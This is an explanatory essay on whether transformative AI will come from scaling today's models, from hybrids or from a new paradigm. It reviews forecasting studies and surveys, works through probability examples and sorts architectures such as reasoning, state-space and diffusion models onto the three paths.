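# Current paradigm, new paradigm or hybrid: three paths to transformative AI

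## Today's approach to AI and the three paths from it

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence (AI) that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Forecasts of its arrival depend on what kind of system the forecaster expects. Today's leading systems share one approach, called the current paradigm. Developers train large neural networks on data that people made, refine them with feedback and reinforcement learning (training by reward), and release them with mostly fixed weights, the numbers that store what a network has learned. This approach may be enough to produce transformative AI if developers keep scaling and refining it, or it may need substantial additions or have to be replaced.

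Each answer calls for a different kind of forecast. Someone who thinks the current paradigm is enough can extend existing trends in computing power and performance. Someone who thinks it needs replacing has to guess when researchers will find a replacement and how long they will take to make it work. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on progress beyond human-level AI, describes scaling as the only one of its four pathways with past data to extrapolate from, and calls forecasts beyond a paradigm shift "quite vacuous".

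The probabilities a forecaster assigns to the three paths can greatly affect her overall forecast, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose she puts 40% on the current paradigm being enough, 40% on it needing additions and 20% on it needing replacement. She thinks the chance of transformative AI by 2040 is 80% in the first case, 50% in the second and 10% in the third. Her overall figure is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 54%. A colleague who accepts all three conditional estimates but swaps the first and last weights gets 40%, which is 14 points lower.

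### What the forecasts are about

The benchmark of the industrial revolution comes from Holden Karnofsky, who in 2016 defined transformative AI for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, compared this with three later definitions and found all four somewhat ambiguous. They still favour the term because an AI system could change society profoundly without matching human thought in every respect. Karnofsky's bar is high because, as they read economic history, electricity and the internal combustion engine each transformed many parts of life, but neither alone changed civilisation as the industrial revolution did.

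Two other terms describe what a machine can do, regardless of its effect on society. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a term used in several surveys of AI researchers, means machines that outperform people at every task.

Even these definitions vary between sources. Genewein and colleagues define AGI as matching the median human on most cognitive tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, defines it as a system that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. The review also cites an older survey wording of HLMI, under which a system need only carry out most professions as well as a typical human.

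Wording of this sort moves forecasts by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2047, while the median for "full automation of labor" was 2116. Part of the gap may reflect the difference between machines being able to do a job and actually being used to do it. As Sarma and colleagues point out, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 could both be right.

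### How developers make a frontier model

A neural network passes data through layers of simple connected units, and its weights set the strength of each connection. Most leading language models use a design called the transformer, whose "attention" mechanism lets the network draw on the most relevant parts of its input. Companies publish little about how they train their strongest models. But *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents six open models and releases their data, code and training logs. The largest has about 375 billion weights and uses about 23 billion of them for any one piece of text.

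Training starts with pretraining. Developers split text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the network estimates the probability of each possible next token. The penalty for each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct token. A probability of 0.25 gives a penalty of about 1.39, and 0.5 gives about 0.69. An algorithm adjusts the network's weights slightly to lower the average penalty, and repeats this across all the text. Predicting the next token in a chemistry paper or a computer program requires some knowledge of chemistry or programming, so the network learns about these subjects as well as grammar.

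The K2-Horizon team trained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual data. The team's pretraining data are not entirely human-made, because they include roughly 10 trillion synthetic tokens generated by software. In a later stage, called mid-training, the team trained the model on a further 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material and increased the amount of text it can handle at once from 32,000 tokens to 512,000.

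Pretraining teaches a network to continue text, so developers then tune it to answer questions, often using human feedback. People compare or rate its answers, and a second network learns to predict their judgements. Developers then train the main model to produce answers that the second network scores highly. OpenAI used this method to make InstructGPT follow instructions. ChatGPT brought the method to the general public in November 2022, as *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) recounts.

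Human ratings are slow to collect, and raters can prefer wrong answers. For some tasks, a program can check the answer instead, such as a proof checker for proofs or a test suite for code. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts such a task many times, and training makes it more likely to repeat the kinds of attempt that passed the check.

The K2 Team trained five copies of its largest model this way, one each for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following. Each copy acted in an environment such as a search engine or a simulated user, and a verifier scored the result. The team then merged the five sets of weights into one model and finished by training it on worked demonstrations. The team's outline of the process includes no separate stage of human ratings, so the standard sequence of pretraining, human feedback and checkable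 tasks is common but not universal.

Each stage's share of computing power varies too. Pretraining used most of the computing power in *K2-Horizon*, but Genewein and colleagues write that across the field the later stages have begun to use as much as general pretraining, or more.

Developers can also use more computation when the model answers. A "reasoning" model writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it gives its final answer, and developers can use reinforcement learning to train it to do this well. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, showed that a model trained this way could score higher in mathematics and coding when it reasoned for longer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) illustrates the difference with a riddle whose answer is a coffee bean. Without a chain of thought, a model answered "sugar cube" and made up a reason why each line fitted. A reasoning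 model checked a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues before it settled on the right answer.

The last ingredient is the software around the model. Developers connect the model to files and to tools such as web browsers and code interpreters. They also write a program, often called scaffolding, that feeds the result of each action back to the model so that it can choose the next one. A model in such a loop is an AI agent. An agent asked to fix a bug can read the code, edit a file, run the tests, read the error message and try again.

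None of this activity normally changes the weights, and Genewein and colleagues call such systems "frozen-parameter models". A user's correction stays available as long as it remains in the text the model is processing, and some systems save notes to reload later, but the network itself does not change. To change it, developers train it further and release a new version. In a typical case, reported in the Straits Times article *DeepSeek pushes out 'faster, leaner' updated AI model*, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a dated minor update on October 17, 2026 to a model it had launched in early September.

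A model with frozen weights lacks continual learning, the ability to acquire lasting skills and knowledge after deployment without losing old ones. The need to retain old ones is a serious constraint because training a network on new material can overwrite what it learned before.

Model weights are only "mostly fixed" because there are experimental exceptions. The Rio Times, in *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), described a November 2026 paper in which researchers at six American universities gave an open model access to its own weights and some graded practice problems in mathematics. The model's best edit raised its accuracy on unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Each session restarted from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate as they would in a deployed model that keeps learning on the job. The newspaper found no independent replication.

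### Scaling and effective compute

Scaling means improving a system by using more computing power ("compute"), more data or a larger model. Raw compute is an incomplete measure of scaling because researchers also find ways to get the same performance from less compute. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying physical computing power by gains in algorithmic efficiency. If a new training method needs a third of the computation to reach a given score, effective compute triples on the same hardware.

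Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of effective compute from three yearly rates. Computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold, spending on hardware about 2.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency about threefold. Multiplied together, these give 11.25, which they round down to tenfold a year, or ten-billion-fold over a decade if all three trends last. They stress that each rate is uncertain, and one estimate they cite puts the efficiency gain at sixfold. That would make the ten-year total about a thousand times larger, so small disagreements about yearly rates lead to very large ones about the 2030s. How much ability a given amount of effective compute produces is a separate and harder question.

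### The three paths

On the continuation path, developers reach transformative AI by scaling and refining the current paradigm. For example, a developer might train a successor to today's models with a thousand times the effective compute and far more practice tasks. An engineer from 2026 would recognise every stage of the training, but the resulting agents would run drug-development programmes from the first hypothesis to the last trial report.

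The hybrid path keeps the current paradigm at the core but needs one or more substantial additions. For example, an engineering firm might use a pretrained language model with two new components. One updates the model's weights after each project while preserving its older skills. The other supplies a world model, an internal model of how an environment changes, which the system can use for prediction and planning. Before proposing a change to a bridge, the system could work out how the load would shift. The pretrained network would still provide much of the system's capability, but the system would not be transformative without the additions.

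On the new-paradigm path, transformative AI is built on a different way of learning or representing knowledge, and today's models are not at its core. Such a system might, for example, start with very little knowledge instead of being trained on a large body of human text. It would learn by acting, first in simulations and then in the physical world, and run on chips whose artificial neurons communicate in brief pulses, as biological neurons do. Language models might have helped its designers write the code, but none would run inside it. Genewein and colleagues include pulse-based hardware and pretraining by reinforcement learning among their examples of a paradigm shift, which they acknowledge are speculative.

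Researchers can work on all three at once. What separates the paths is the system that ends up doing the transformative work.

The idea of a scientific paradigm comes from *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) by the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn. For Kuhn, a paradigm was an achievement, such as Newton's mechanics, that gave a scientific community its model problems, methods and standards for a good answer. Scientists work within a paradigm until they accumulate many results they cannot explain. A revolution may then replace it with another that changes even which questions seem worth asking.

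AI writers use "paradigm" more loosely than Kuhn did, usually to mean a recipe for building systems. A new recipe need not be a revolution in Kuhn's sense, since engineers could adopt a new architecture and go on judging it by the same tests. Genewein and colleagues reserve "paradigm shift" for changes as large as completely novel architectures or training procedures. They count continual learning and much longer memory as "evolutions" of the current paradigm, but also call the move to longer memory a "critical shift". Their category of evolutions covers both the continuation and the hybrid path. The border between those two paths is disputed, and forecasters who build scenario models have to draw it themselves.

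A fourth possibility is that none of the paths leads to transformative AI for a long time. In the invented example above, the first forecaster's 54% leaves 46% for arrival after 2040 or never. AI research has stalled before. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone count two "AI winters", periods when interest receded, one after the enthusiasm that began in the 1950s and another after the wave of the 1980s. Sarma and colleagues list possible causes of a third, including a technical plateau, a shortage of computing power, tighter credit, public backlash and regulation. Only the first concerns whether the methods work, so a paradigm capable of producing transformative AI could still be stalled by a lack of funding or by regulation.

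Existing AI models would still spread even if the best models stopped improving. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if better hardware and algorithms keep cutting the computing cost of a fixed task by three-quarters each year, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

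## How forecasters have modelled the three paths

*Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) treats the choice between the current paradigm, a hybrid and a new paradigm as an explicit variable. The researchers asked experts to score each option for likelihood and impact, along with dozens of other conditions that might shape the arrival of advanced AI. All three worked at the National Intelligence University in the United States and wanted scenarios that security planners could prepare for. They write that they did not aim to predict which technological path AI would take.

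### A grid of possible futures

Their method, general morphological analysis, is meant for problems with many interacting parts that are hard to measure. An analyst divides the problem into dimensions and lists a few possible conditions for each. A complete scenario combines one condition from each dimension. Three paradigms, four speeds of takeoff (the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it) and three arrival periods would give 3 × 4 × 3 = 36 scenarios.

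The analyst then compares conditions two at a time and rules out pairs that contradict each other. She might decide that powerful AI cannot both arrive within 20 years and take many decades to develop, which removes three of the 36 scenarios, one for each paradigm. A small group of experts usually makes these judgements together, leaving a shorter list of internally consistent scenarios.

Kilian and colleagues built their grid from 14 dimensions. Six concern the technology: its capability, speed of transition, diffusion, arrival date, paradigm, and the "accelerant" that sets off rapid progress. Three cover competition and the main risks. The other five are about control, including safety methods, governance, and who builds the system.

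The paradigm dimension has three conditions. "Current paradigm" means that existing machine-learning methods can scale up to AGI. "New approach" means that high-level systems require an entirely new paradigm, such as a new mode of learning or a fundamental insight into intelligence. "Hybrid approach" means that current methods are on the right track but need additional techniques, such as common-sense reasoning. In *Definitions for Conditions*, a sheet whose entries closely match the survey's, the hybrid option is called "Current paradigm plus".

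In these definitions, the researchers listed "system two reasoning", a psychology term for slow, deliberate thought, as something that might need a new paradigm. Two years later, OpenAI trained o1 to reason in steps. A respondent who doubted in 2022 that existing methods could ever produce deliberate reasoning might have favoured "new" then and "current" now.

### What the scores measure

The researchers collected 79 surveys on likelihood and 42 on impact, where the questions called for more speculation. They approached AI companies, universities, analysts of emerging risks and online AI alignment forums. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Respondents who rated their own knowledge as basic gave widely scattered scores, while those who reported more expertise stayed closer to the average.

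| Condition | Likelihood score | Impact score | Likelihood as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current paradigm | 0.50 | 0.76 | 27% |
| New paradigm | 0.60 | 0.34 | 33% |
| Hybrid paradigm | 0.72 | 0.42 | 40% |

The survey asked what effect each condition would have on society and security, and higher impact scores meant more harmful effects. An AI arms race scored 0.86, while international cooperation scored 0.13. The 0.76 for the current paradigm therefore means that respondents found this path the most threatening of the three, not that they expected it to change the world most. A new paradigm that ended most disease without upsetting international security could score very low.

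The likelihood scores cannot be read as probabilities. As Kilian and colleagues define them, the three options are mutually exclusive, since AGI does not require a new paradigm if existing methods can scale to it. The probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes can add up to at most 1, but these scores add up to 1.82.

Likelihoods add up to more than 1 in all 14 dimensions of the survey, from 1.36 for international governance to 2.16 for race dynamics. Even the three arrival periods total 1.51. Conditions averaged 0.55 in dimensions with three options and 0.51 in dimensions with four, whereas the probabilities of mutually exclusive conditions would average at most 0.33 and 0.25. Respondents seem to have rated each condition near the middle of a scale without accounting for the alternatives.

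Some participants objected that the options in several dimensions, including paradigm, were not mutually exclusive. The researchers told respondents to judge each condition independently and presented the exercise as a ranking along a spectrum. They also warn that expert judgement is prone to bias and that past predictions about AI have a poor record.

The shares in the last column of the table are the paradigm scores divided by 1.82. Kilian and colleagues did not calculate these shares, which depend on two untested assumptions. The first is that a score of 0.60 means exactly 1.2 times as probable as a score of 0.50, and the second is that one of the three options must come true, which rules out advanced AI never arriving. The order of the scores is more trustworthy than the percentages, although the published table has no margins of error. The order is evidence that this group, shortly before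 ChatGPT appeared, thought a hybrid more likely than either alternative.

### From pairs of conditions to four stories

Next, the researchers paired each condition with conditions from other dimensions and averaged the scores. "Current paradigm" has a likelihood of 0.50 and "fast takeoff" has 0.45, so the pair gets 0.475.

That figure is too high to be the probability that both happen, which cannot exceed the probability of the less likely one, 0.45. If the two were independent, the probability of both would be 0.50 × 0.45, or 0.225. The true probability could be higher or lower, depending on whether success with current methods makes a fast takeoff more or less likely, and averaging the two scores does not account for this.

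The researchers then used an algorithm called k-means to sort the pairs into clusters. The user chooses the number of clusters, and the algorithm places that many centre points among the data. It assigns each item to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. The researchers used four clusters, matched each condition to the cluster where it scored highest, and wrote a future scenario around each cluster.

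| Future | Paradigm | What happens | Arrival of advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing Act | New | Countries turn inward, AI improves little, and an individual or small group finds a new approach that takes decades to develop | After about 2062 |
| Accelerating Change | None named | Technology giants in several countries compete, and change outruns the institutions meant to manage it | About 2042 to 2062 |
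| Shadow Intelligent Networks | Hybrid | Many limited AI agents develop general abilities by communicating across networks | About 2042 to 2062 |
| Emergence | Current | During an arms race, a centralised programme in Asia sets off a fast takeoff | Before about 2042 |

Kilian and colleagues consider *Emergence* the least likely of the four and the most consequential. K-means groups pairs with similar scores, whether or not they fit the same scenario, so the table doesn't show which paradigm leads to which future. For example, two pairs that differ in both paradigm and takeoff have almost the same scores. "New paradigm" with "fast takeoff" has an average impact of 0.61 and an average likelihood of 0.525, while "current paradigm" with "competitive takeoff" has 0.63 and 0.525.

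The trigger in *Emergence* is also less tied to current methods than the story suggests. It is a compute overhang, meaning that a better algorithm could suddenly use existing hardware far more effectively. The researchers' definition allows the improvement to come from a new algorithm, an overlooked insight or a new paradigm, so the same trigger could also start a very different story in which a new paradigm replaces current methods.

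The researchers also ran a network analysis, which linked conditions with correlated scores and found two communities. One includes the current paradigm, fast takeoff, arrival within 20 years, an arms race, compute overhang and centralised control. The other includes the hybrid and new paradigms, international cooperation, strong governance and arrival after more than 40 years.

The analysis may largely have separated conditions that respondents found alarming from those they found reassuring. That would explain the two communities more simply than a link between each path and its conditions. Among the conditions with published scores, all those in the current paradigm's community scored at least 0.53 for impact, and all those in the other community scored 0.56 or less.

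Kilian and colleagues also give inconsistent figures for the size of the grid. They write that it has 47 conditions, but their table lists 46. Their total of 15,116,544 possible scenarios also implies 46, since it equals 4⁴ × 3¹⁰ (four dimensions with four conditions each and ten with three). They report clustering 1,120 pairs, although 46 conditions allow only 981 pairs across different dimensions.

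The most likely explanation for the extra pairs is that three "superintelligence scenarios", which the researchers define in an appendix but leave out of the table of scores, remained in the data. Including them gives 1,119 pairs. If so, the consistency check removed almost only pairs from within the same dimension, and the researchers would have missed the method's main benefit, which is to rule out futures that contradict themselves. This doesn't change the three paradigm scores, but it weakens the case for the futures built on them.

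### Routes that can succeed side by side

Other risk models handle combinations of events more explicitly. Kilian and colleagues name one such model as an inspiration, Seth Baum and Anthony Barrett's *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016). It is a fault tree that covers both how people build an AI system and some features of the system itself. A fault tree starts with an unwanted event and works backwards to its causes. If several causes must occur together, the analyst multiplies the probability of the first by the probability of each later one given those before it. If any one cause is enough, she calculates the chance that at least one occurs. In both cases, she has to decide how the causes relate to one another.

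The Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR) project used a diagram with a similar purpose. Its nodes are hypotheses and points of disagreement, and its links show how the answer to one question affects another. Its output is the likelihood of various ways advanced AI could go badly wrong. *Paths To High-Level Machine Intelligence*, written with collaborators including David Manheim, Aryeh Englander and Ross Gruetzemacher, covers the part of the diagram about the arrival of HLMI.

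That part separates progress in hardware from progress in AI itself. For AI, the project considers three ways to estimate when HLMI might arrive: examining specific technical routes, comparing HLMI with other developments in history, and extrapolating from progress in automation and in subfields of AI. The technical routes include current deep learning plus "business-as-usual" advances, hybrids of statistical and symbolic AI, and whole brain emulation, a working simulation of a human brain.

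Current deep learning with ordinary advances matches the continuation path, and brain emulation clearly belongs to the new-paradigm path. A hybrid of statistical and symbolic AI combines learned patterns with explicit rules or logic. The hybrid path is broader, since it could instead depend on continual learning or a better world model. A statistical-symbolic system could also fall outside the hybrid path, if the symbolic part provided most of its capabilities and the pretrained network played only a minor role.

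Unlike the survey, a diagram of separate routes allows for more than one route to succeed. In a made-up example, a forecaster gives current deep learning a 50% chance of producing HLMI by 2040, a statistical-symbolic hybrid 30% and brain emulation 5%. Adding these to get 85% would double-count the cases in which two routes succeed. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (0.5 × 0.7 × 0.95), or about 67%. If they all depend on the same scarce chips, they are likely to succeed or fail together, and the overall chance could be as low as 50%.

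The survey's total of 1.82 may therefore mean that respondents judged whether each approach *could* lead to advanced AI, in which case several high scores would be consistent. But the survey defined the new-paradigm option as a claim that advanced AI *requires* something new, and nobody can consistently think that likely while also thinking that current methods will probably be enough. Forecasters need to separate whether an approach could work from whether it is necessary. If two approaches could work, the forecast should be about which one produces advanced AI first.

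The numbers in the MTAIR diagram still come from someone's estimates. Its collaborators wanted to help readers understand why knowledgeable people disagree, and the diagram is better for that than for predicting dates. Two people can enter their own answers into the same diagram and find which question accounts for most of the gap between their forecasts.

### RAND's three archetypes

In a review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues classify forecasters instead of technologies. They describe three archetypes, or idealised positions, and explain them through cruxes, questions whose answers would move people from one position to another. Their dates use the review's work-based definition of AGI.

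Scaling maximalists expect more compute, helped by incremental improvements and AI-assisted research, to produce AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Paradigm shift advocates think AGI will take more than scaling. Some expect targeted innovations to be enough and put AGI between the mid-2030s and the 2040s. The most sceptical expect deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks, to reach fundamental limits, and put AGI in the 2050s or later. Economic sceptics can accept any of these dates for AGI itself, but expect regulation, organisational change and the slow construction of physical infrastructure to delay its economic effects until the 2040s or later.

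Continuation corresponds to scaling maximalism, but the hybrid and new-paradigm paths share a single archetype, the paradigm shift advocates. Sarma and colleagues write that these advocates all expect the path to AGI to run through deep learning. But in their summary table, the most sceptical members of this camp expect deep learning to fail and a new paradigm to be required. It is therefore unclear whether the archetype includes people who expect AGI to come from a system with no deep learning in it.

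Economic scepticism is about how fast society will put AI to use, so one person could be both a scaling maximalist about the technology and an economic sceptic about its effects. The archetypes therefore cannot be treated as three mutually exclusive outcomes with probabilities that add up to 1, and neither can the survey scores.

The review's "capability crux" is closer to a test of the paths. The crux is whether scaling existing architectures will be enough for AGI or fundamentally new approaches will be required. Sarma and colleagues divide this into two questions, whether performance will keep improving with scale and whether that improvement leads to general intelligence. A forecaster could answer yes to the first and no to the second, and so expect scores to keep rising while the systems still cannot do most jobs.

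Further gains on benchmarks would therefore do little to show which side is right, since both expect them. Sarma and colleagues would look at models whose training runs cost $10 billion or more. Strong performance on unfamiliar problems, questions about cause and effect, and long multistep tasks would favour continuation. If performance stayed poor despite huge increases in compute, that would strengthen the case for new approaches. They acknowledge that researchers don't yet have a reliable way to tell real generalisation from sophisticated reuse of familiar patterns.

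Even a clear negative result would only lower the probability of continuation. A forecaster would still not know how to divide the lost probability between the hybrid and new-paradigm paths. That would require a further test, such as adding a memory or planning component to the same models and checking whether the failures disappeared. Success would favour a hybrid, while repeated failure with many different additions would strengthen the case for replacing the core.

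Sarma and colleagues describe their work as a synthesis of published views, and they did not survey experts to find out how many hold the position each archetype describes. Language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of the prose, which the human researchers checked and revised. The archetypes help readers place an argument, but they provide no evidence about which position is most popular or most likely to be right.

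### Pathways beyond AGI

Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind start later, once AGI exists. They ask how AI might progress from there to artificial superintelligence, which they describe informally as a system more capable than large organisations of people. They consider four pathways. Developers could keep scaling up, or researchers could find a new paradigm. Many AGI systems could cooperate so well that the group becomes superintelligent. AI could also speed up AI research, producing better systems that speed it up further.

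They expect work to proceed on several of these pathways at once, with progress on one helping the others. Only scaling and paradigm shifts concern what kind of system the AI is. A cooperating group of AIs or a team of automated AI researchers could consist of today's type of model, hybrids, or something new. A forecaster who expects cooperation or self-improvement to lead to superintelligence still has to decide which paradigm will lead to AGI.

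Genewein and colleagues also think the paths are connected, which scoring each one separately would miss. They think true paradigm shifts are likely to come in response to the limits of the current paradigm. While existing methods keep improving, companies have good reason to keep spending on them. If progress stalls, more researchers and money should move to alternatives. On this view, a stall in the current paradigm makes a new one more likely to emerge, although it may also mean a delay while the replacement matures.

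Their list of seven possible bottlenecks reflects the same idea. They suggest a paradigm shift as a possible remedy for three of them: a shortage of training data, the possibility that pretrained neural networks cannot reach AGI, and the possibility that systems trained on human concepts cannot form new ones. The other four include rising costs and a deliberate slowdown, which a new way of learning might do little to address. A forecaster who expects progress to slow therefore needs to ask why before moving any probability to the new-paradigm path.

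They doubt that forecasters can predict a paradigm shift or what follows it, and they call predicting "true" shifts and their effects "near impossible". This is most convincing about the content of a shift, because anyone who could describe the next paradigm in working detail would already have done much of the work of inventing it. Timing is also hard to predict, because it depends partly on ideas that nobody has had yet.

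The claim is weaker when applied to whether a shift will be *needed*, because evidence about existing systems bears directly on that question. Failures that persist despite more compute and every obvious addition should raise the probability that a shift is needed, and steady progress on those failures should lower it. A forecaster can reasonably put 20% on the current paradigm needing replacement without any idea of what would replace it.

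Forecasts should include the new-paradigm path even though it is hard to predict. A model that covers only scaling gives new paradigms a probability of zero, which is too confident for something unpredictable. Genewein and colleagues also say that forecasters should not dismiss this path. They recommend more research on theories of intelligence that apply to any paradigm, such as Universal AI, a mathematical account of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. Forecasters can use such a theory to set limits on what any future system could achieve, but not to predict when someone will build one.

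## Where continuation ends and a new paradigm begins

Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 are hard to place on any one of the three paths. The 2022 survey by Kilian and colleagues had suggested that deliberate reasoning might need a new paradigm. A respondent to that survey could now defend classifying these models as the current paradigm, a new paradigm or a hybrid.

She could call it a new paradigm, because the survey counted a new mode of learning as a new paradigm. She could call it a hybrid, because developers kept the pretrained model and added a technique. She could call it continuation, because the network was still a transformer and developers had been tuning language models with reinforcement learning since InstructGPT. Genewein and colleagues treat it as continuation, since they include both reinforcement learning and chain-of-thought reasoning in the current paradigm.

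However, they wrote that description after reasoning models had succeeded. The definition of "current" needs a date. If it means whatever the leading companies are doing, every addition that works will have become part of the paradigm by the time anyone scores the forecast, and a prediction of continuation can hardly be wrong.

Where the current paradigm ends also depends on how broadly "paradigm" is defined. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) divides the field into three foundational paradigms: symbolic AI (programs built on explicit rules), classical statistical learning and deep learning. Under that definition, a system without a language model would still belong to the current paradigm if it used deep networks. Genewein and colleagues define paradigms much more narrowly, but the boundaries are still unclear. They list explicit world models among possible paradigm shifts,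 but discuss robust internal world models as part of the current paradigm's evolution.

### Five questions

Published definitions disagree partly because they track different features of a system. Five questions separate those features.

1. What is the learning signal, and where do the data come from? Today's models learn mainly by predicting text that people wrote, then from ratings and automatic checks. A system that learned from its own experience from the start would be a much larger departure than one that practises after reading the web.

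2. Do the weights change after deployment? *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) quotes a 2024 definition from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, under which a model's parameters "usually remain fixed after deployment". Continual learning would end that practice even if everything else stayed the same.

3. Is the architecture different? In a standard transformer, attention compares each token with the others, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. Fichtl, Bohn and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging Quadratic Attention*, review designs that avoid this cost. They think such designs could soon challenge pure-attention transformers, particularly in specialised fields and on small devices.

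4. Do earlier scaling trends still predict performance? If a new system follows the old curve, or the same curve shifted upwards, a forecaster can keep extrapolating. If it follows a curve nobody has measured, her past data lose most of their value.

5. Do existing models, data and chips carry over? A system that can use them should reach a large scale sooner. Hardware also influences which ideas succeed. In Latent Space's *MPT-7B and The Beginning of Context=Infinity*, a 2023 podcast, Abhinav Venigalla of the AI company MosaicML observed that popular models always run fast on today's hardware, because nobody would have developed a slow one.

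A system's path depends mainly on what is at its core, not on how many changes were made. A system that replaces the large pretrained network is on the new-paradigm path. One that keeps the network but depends on a substantial addition, such as weight updates during deployment, is a hybrid. Better training, or a more efficient component that does the same work, is continuation.

A new architecture alone therefore doesn't determine whether an approach counts as a new paradigm. Whether existing scaling trends still hold doesn't settle this either, but it does determine whether a forecaster can still use her old data.

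The table applies this rule to six kinds of system, with the methods of late 2026 as the baseline. A state-space model keeps a running summary of a text instead of looking back at every token, and developers now combine state-space layers with attention. A diffusion language model starts with blanked-out or scrambled text and restores many words at once over several passes. A model that reasons in hidden states keeps its intermediate steps as numbers instead of writing them out. Joint-embedding world models predict abstract features of a scene. Brain-like systems borrow learning rules or pulse-based signals from biology.

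| System | Learning signal and data | Weights after deployment | Architecture | Earlier scaling trends | What carries over | Path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models | Human text, then rewards for correct answers | Fixed | Same | Partly hold; longer reasoning adds a new trend | Models, data and chips | Continuation |
| State-space and transformer mixtures | Same as today | Fixed | Partly new | Similar, with better efficiency in early tests | Data and chips, some software | Continuation |
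| Diffusion language models | Human text, with missing words to restore | Fixed | Often a transformer, used differently | Need new measurements | Data, chips and parts of models | Continuation |
| Reasoning in hidden states | Human text, sometimes rewards for answers | Fixed | Usually a transformer with a loop | Unclear | Most models, data and chips | Continuation, or hybrid if the loop proves essential |
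| Joint-embedding world models | Video and other recordings, with features to predict | Usually fixed | Deep networks, arranged differently | Language trends do not apply | Chips, but little from language models | New paradigm, or hybrid if attached to a language model |
| Brain-like learning systems | Often the system's own experience | Often change with use | New | None established | Perhaps not even chips | New paradigm |

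The last four rows describe typical designs, and a developer could build a version that deserves a different label.

Reasoning models count as continuation. The one real change is that they learn partly from their own checked attempts instead of from text that people wrote. A forecaster who set her baseline in early 2022 could reasonably call them a hybrid. "New paradigm" is the hardest label to defend, since developers started from existing pretrained networks and kept the same architecture and chips.

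The survey's definition was flawed because it used an ability to identify a method. Developers got a good deal of deliberate reasoning by adding a training stage to the old paradigm. The five questions are about how a system works, so a surprising new ability would not change the answers.

Nathan Lambert's *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* (Interconnects, March 2026) describes a fairly clean experiment on mixing state-space and transformer layers. His team built a model with 7 billion weights to be almost identical to an earlier transformer except in architecture. Three of every four layers are recurrent, meaning they compress what came before into a running summary, and the fourth uses attention.

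The team compared five designs. This mixture did best, followed by a purely recurrent version, the standard transformer, and two designs using a different recurrent layer called Mamba-2. The gaps persisted as the team added weights and compute, and the final model trained about twice as efficiently as its predecessor. A forecaster could treat that as a gain in effective compute and keep her existing trend. Ai2, the institute that develops the Olmo models, warns that average error across all tokens is too coarse a measure for such comparisons because it hides differences in particular abilities.

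The recipe that had worked for the older transformer carried over less well in the later stages of training. The new model trained with it did better than that transformer on knowledge but worse on extended reasoning. Reinforcement learning also took more compute than it had on the older model, because immature open-source software erased the expected savings. Lambert expected the software problems to take another three to six months to fix. Such problems are a reason to expect delay when an architecture changes, even if the rest of the paradigm stays the same.

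### Degrees of departure

New paradigms can differ greatly in how much they share with today's models. Scott Alexander pictures this as a family tree in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. The main steps he lists toward modern language models are neural networks in the 1950s, multilayer networks in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, transformers in 2017, chatbots tuned with human feedback in 2022 and chain-of-thought reasoning in 2024. He asks which of these will be the most recent common ancestor of language models and the first AGI.

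An older common ancestor means a larger departure from the current paradigm. Alexander thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks and probably deep learning. He describes Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, as expecting the first AGIs to come from deep learning but not from language models. That would put the split between 2010 and 2017. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the current approach, expects a combination of deep learning and something else.

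Marcus's proposal does not fit neatly on a tree, because branches do not rejoin, while engineers often combine old ideas with new ones. As a small example, Olmo Hybrid places recurrent layers, which come from a line of research older than the transformer, between attention layers.

A new system's ancestry is also a poor guide to what it can reuse. Alexander points out that AI companies have already scaled up their computing power, so a company that bet on a paradigm invented in 2030 could quickly give it a lot of compute. That is plausible for anything that runs well on existing chips. But a pulse-based system that needed its own hardware would have to wait for factories to make that hardware, even if the system were as closely related to today's networks as LeCun's preferred designs.

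### The Frankle–Rush bet

The AI researcher Jonathan Frankle has publicly bet Sasha Rush, also an AI researcher, that a "Transformer-like model" will still hold the state of the art on most benchmarked language tasks on January 1, 2027. *Is attention all you need?*, a Manifold prediction market on the bet, quotes the proposition.

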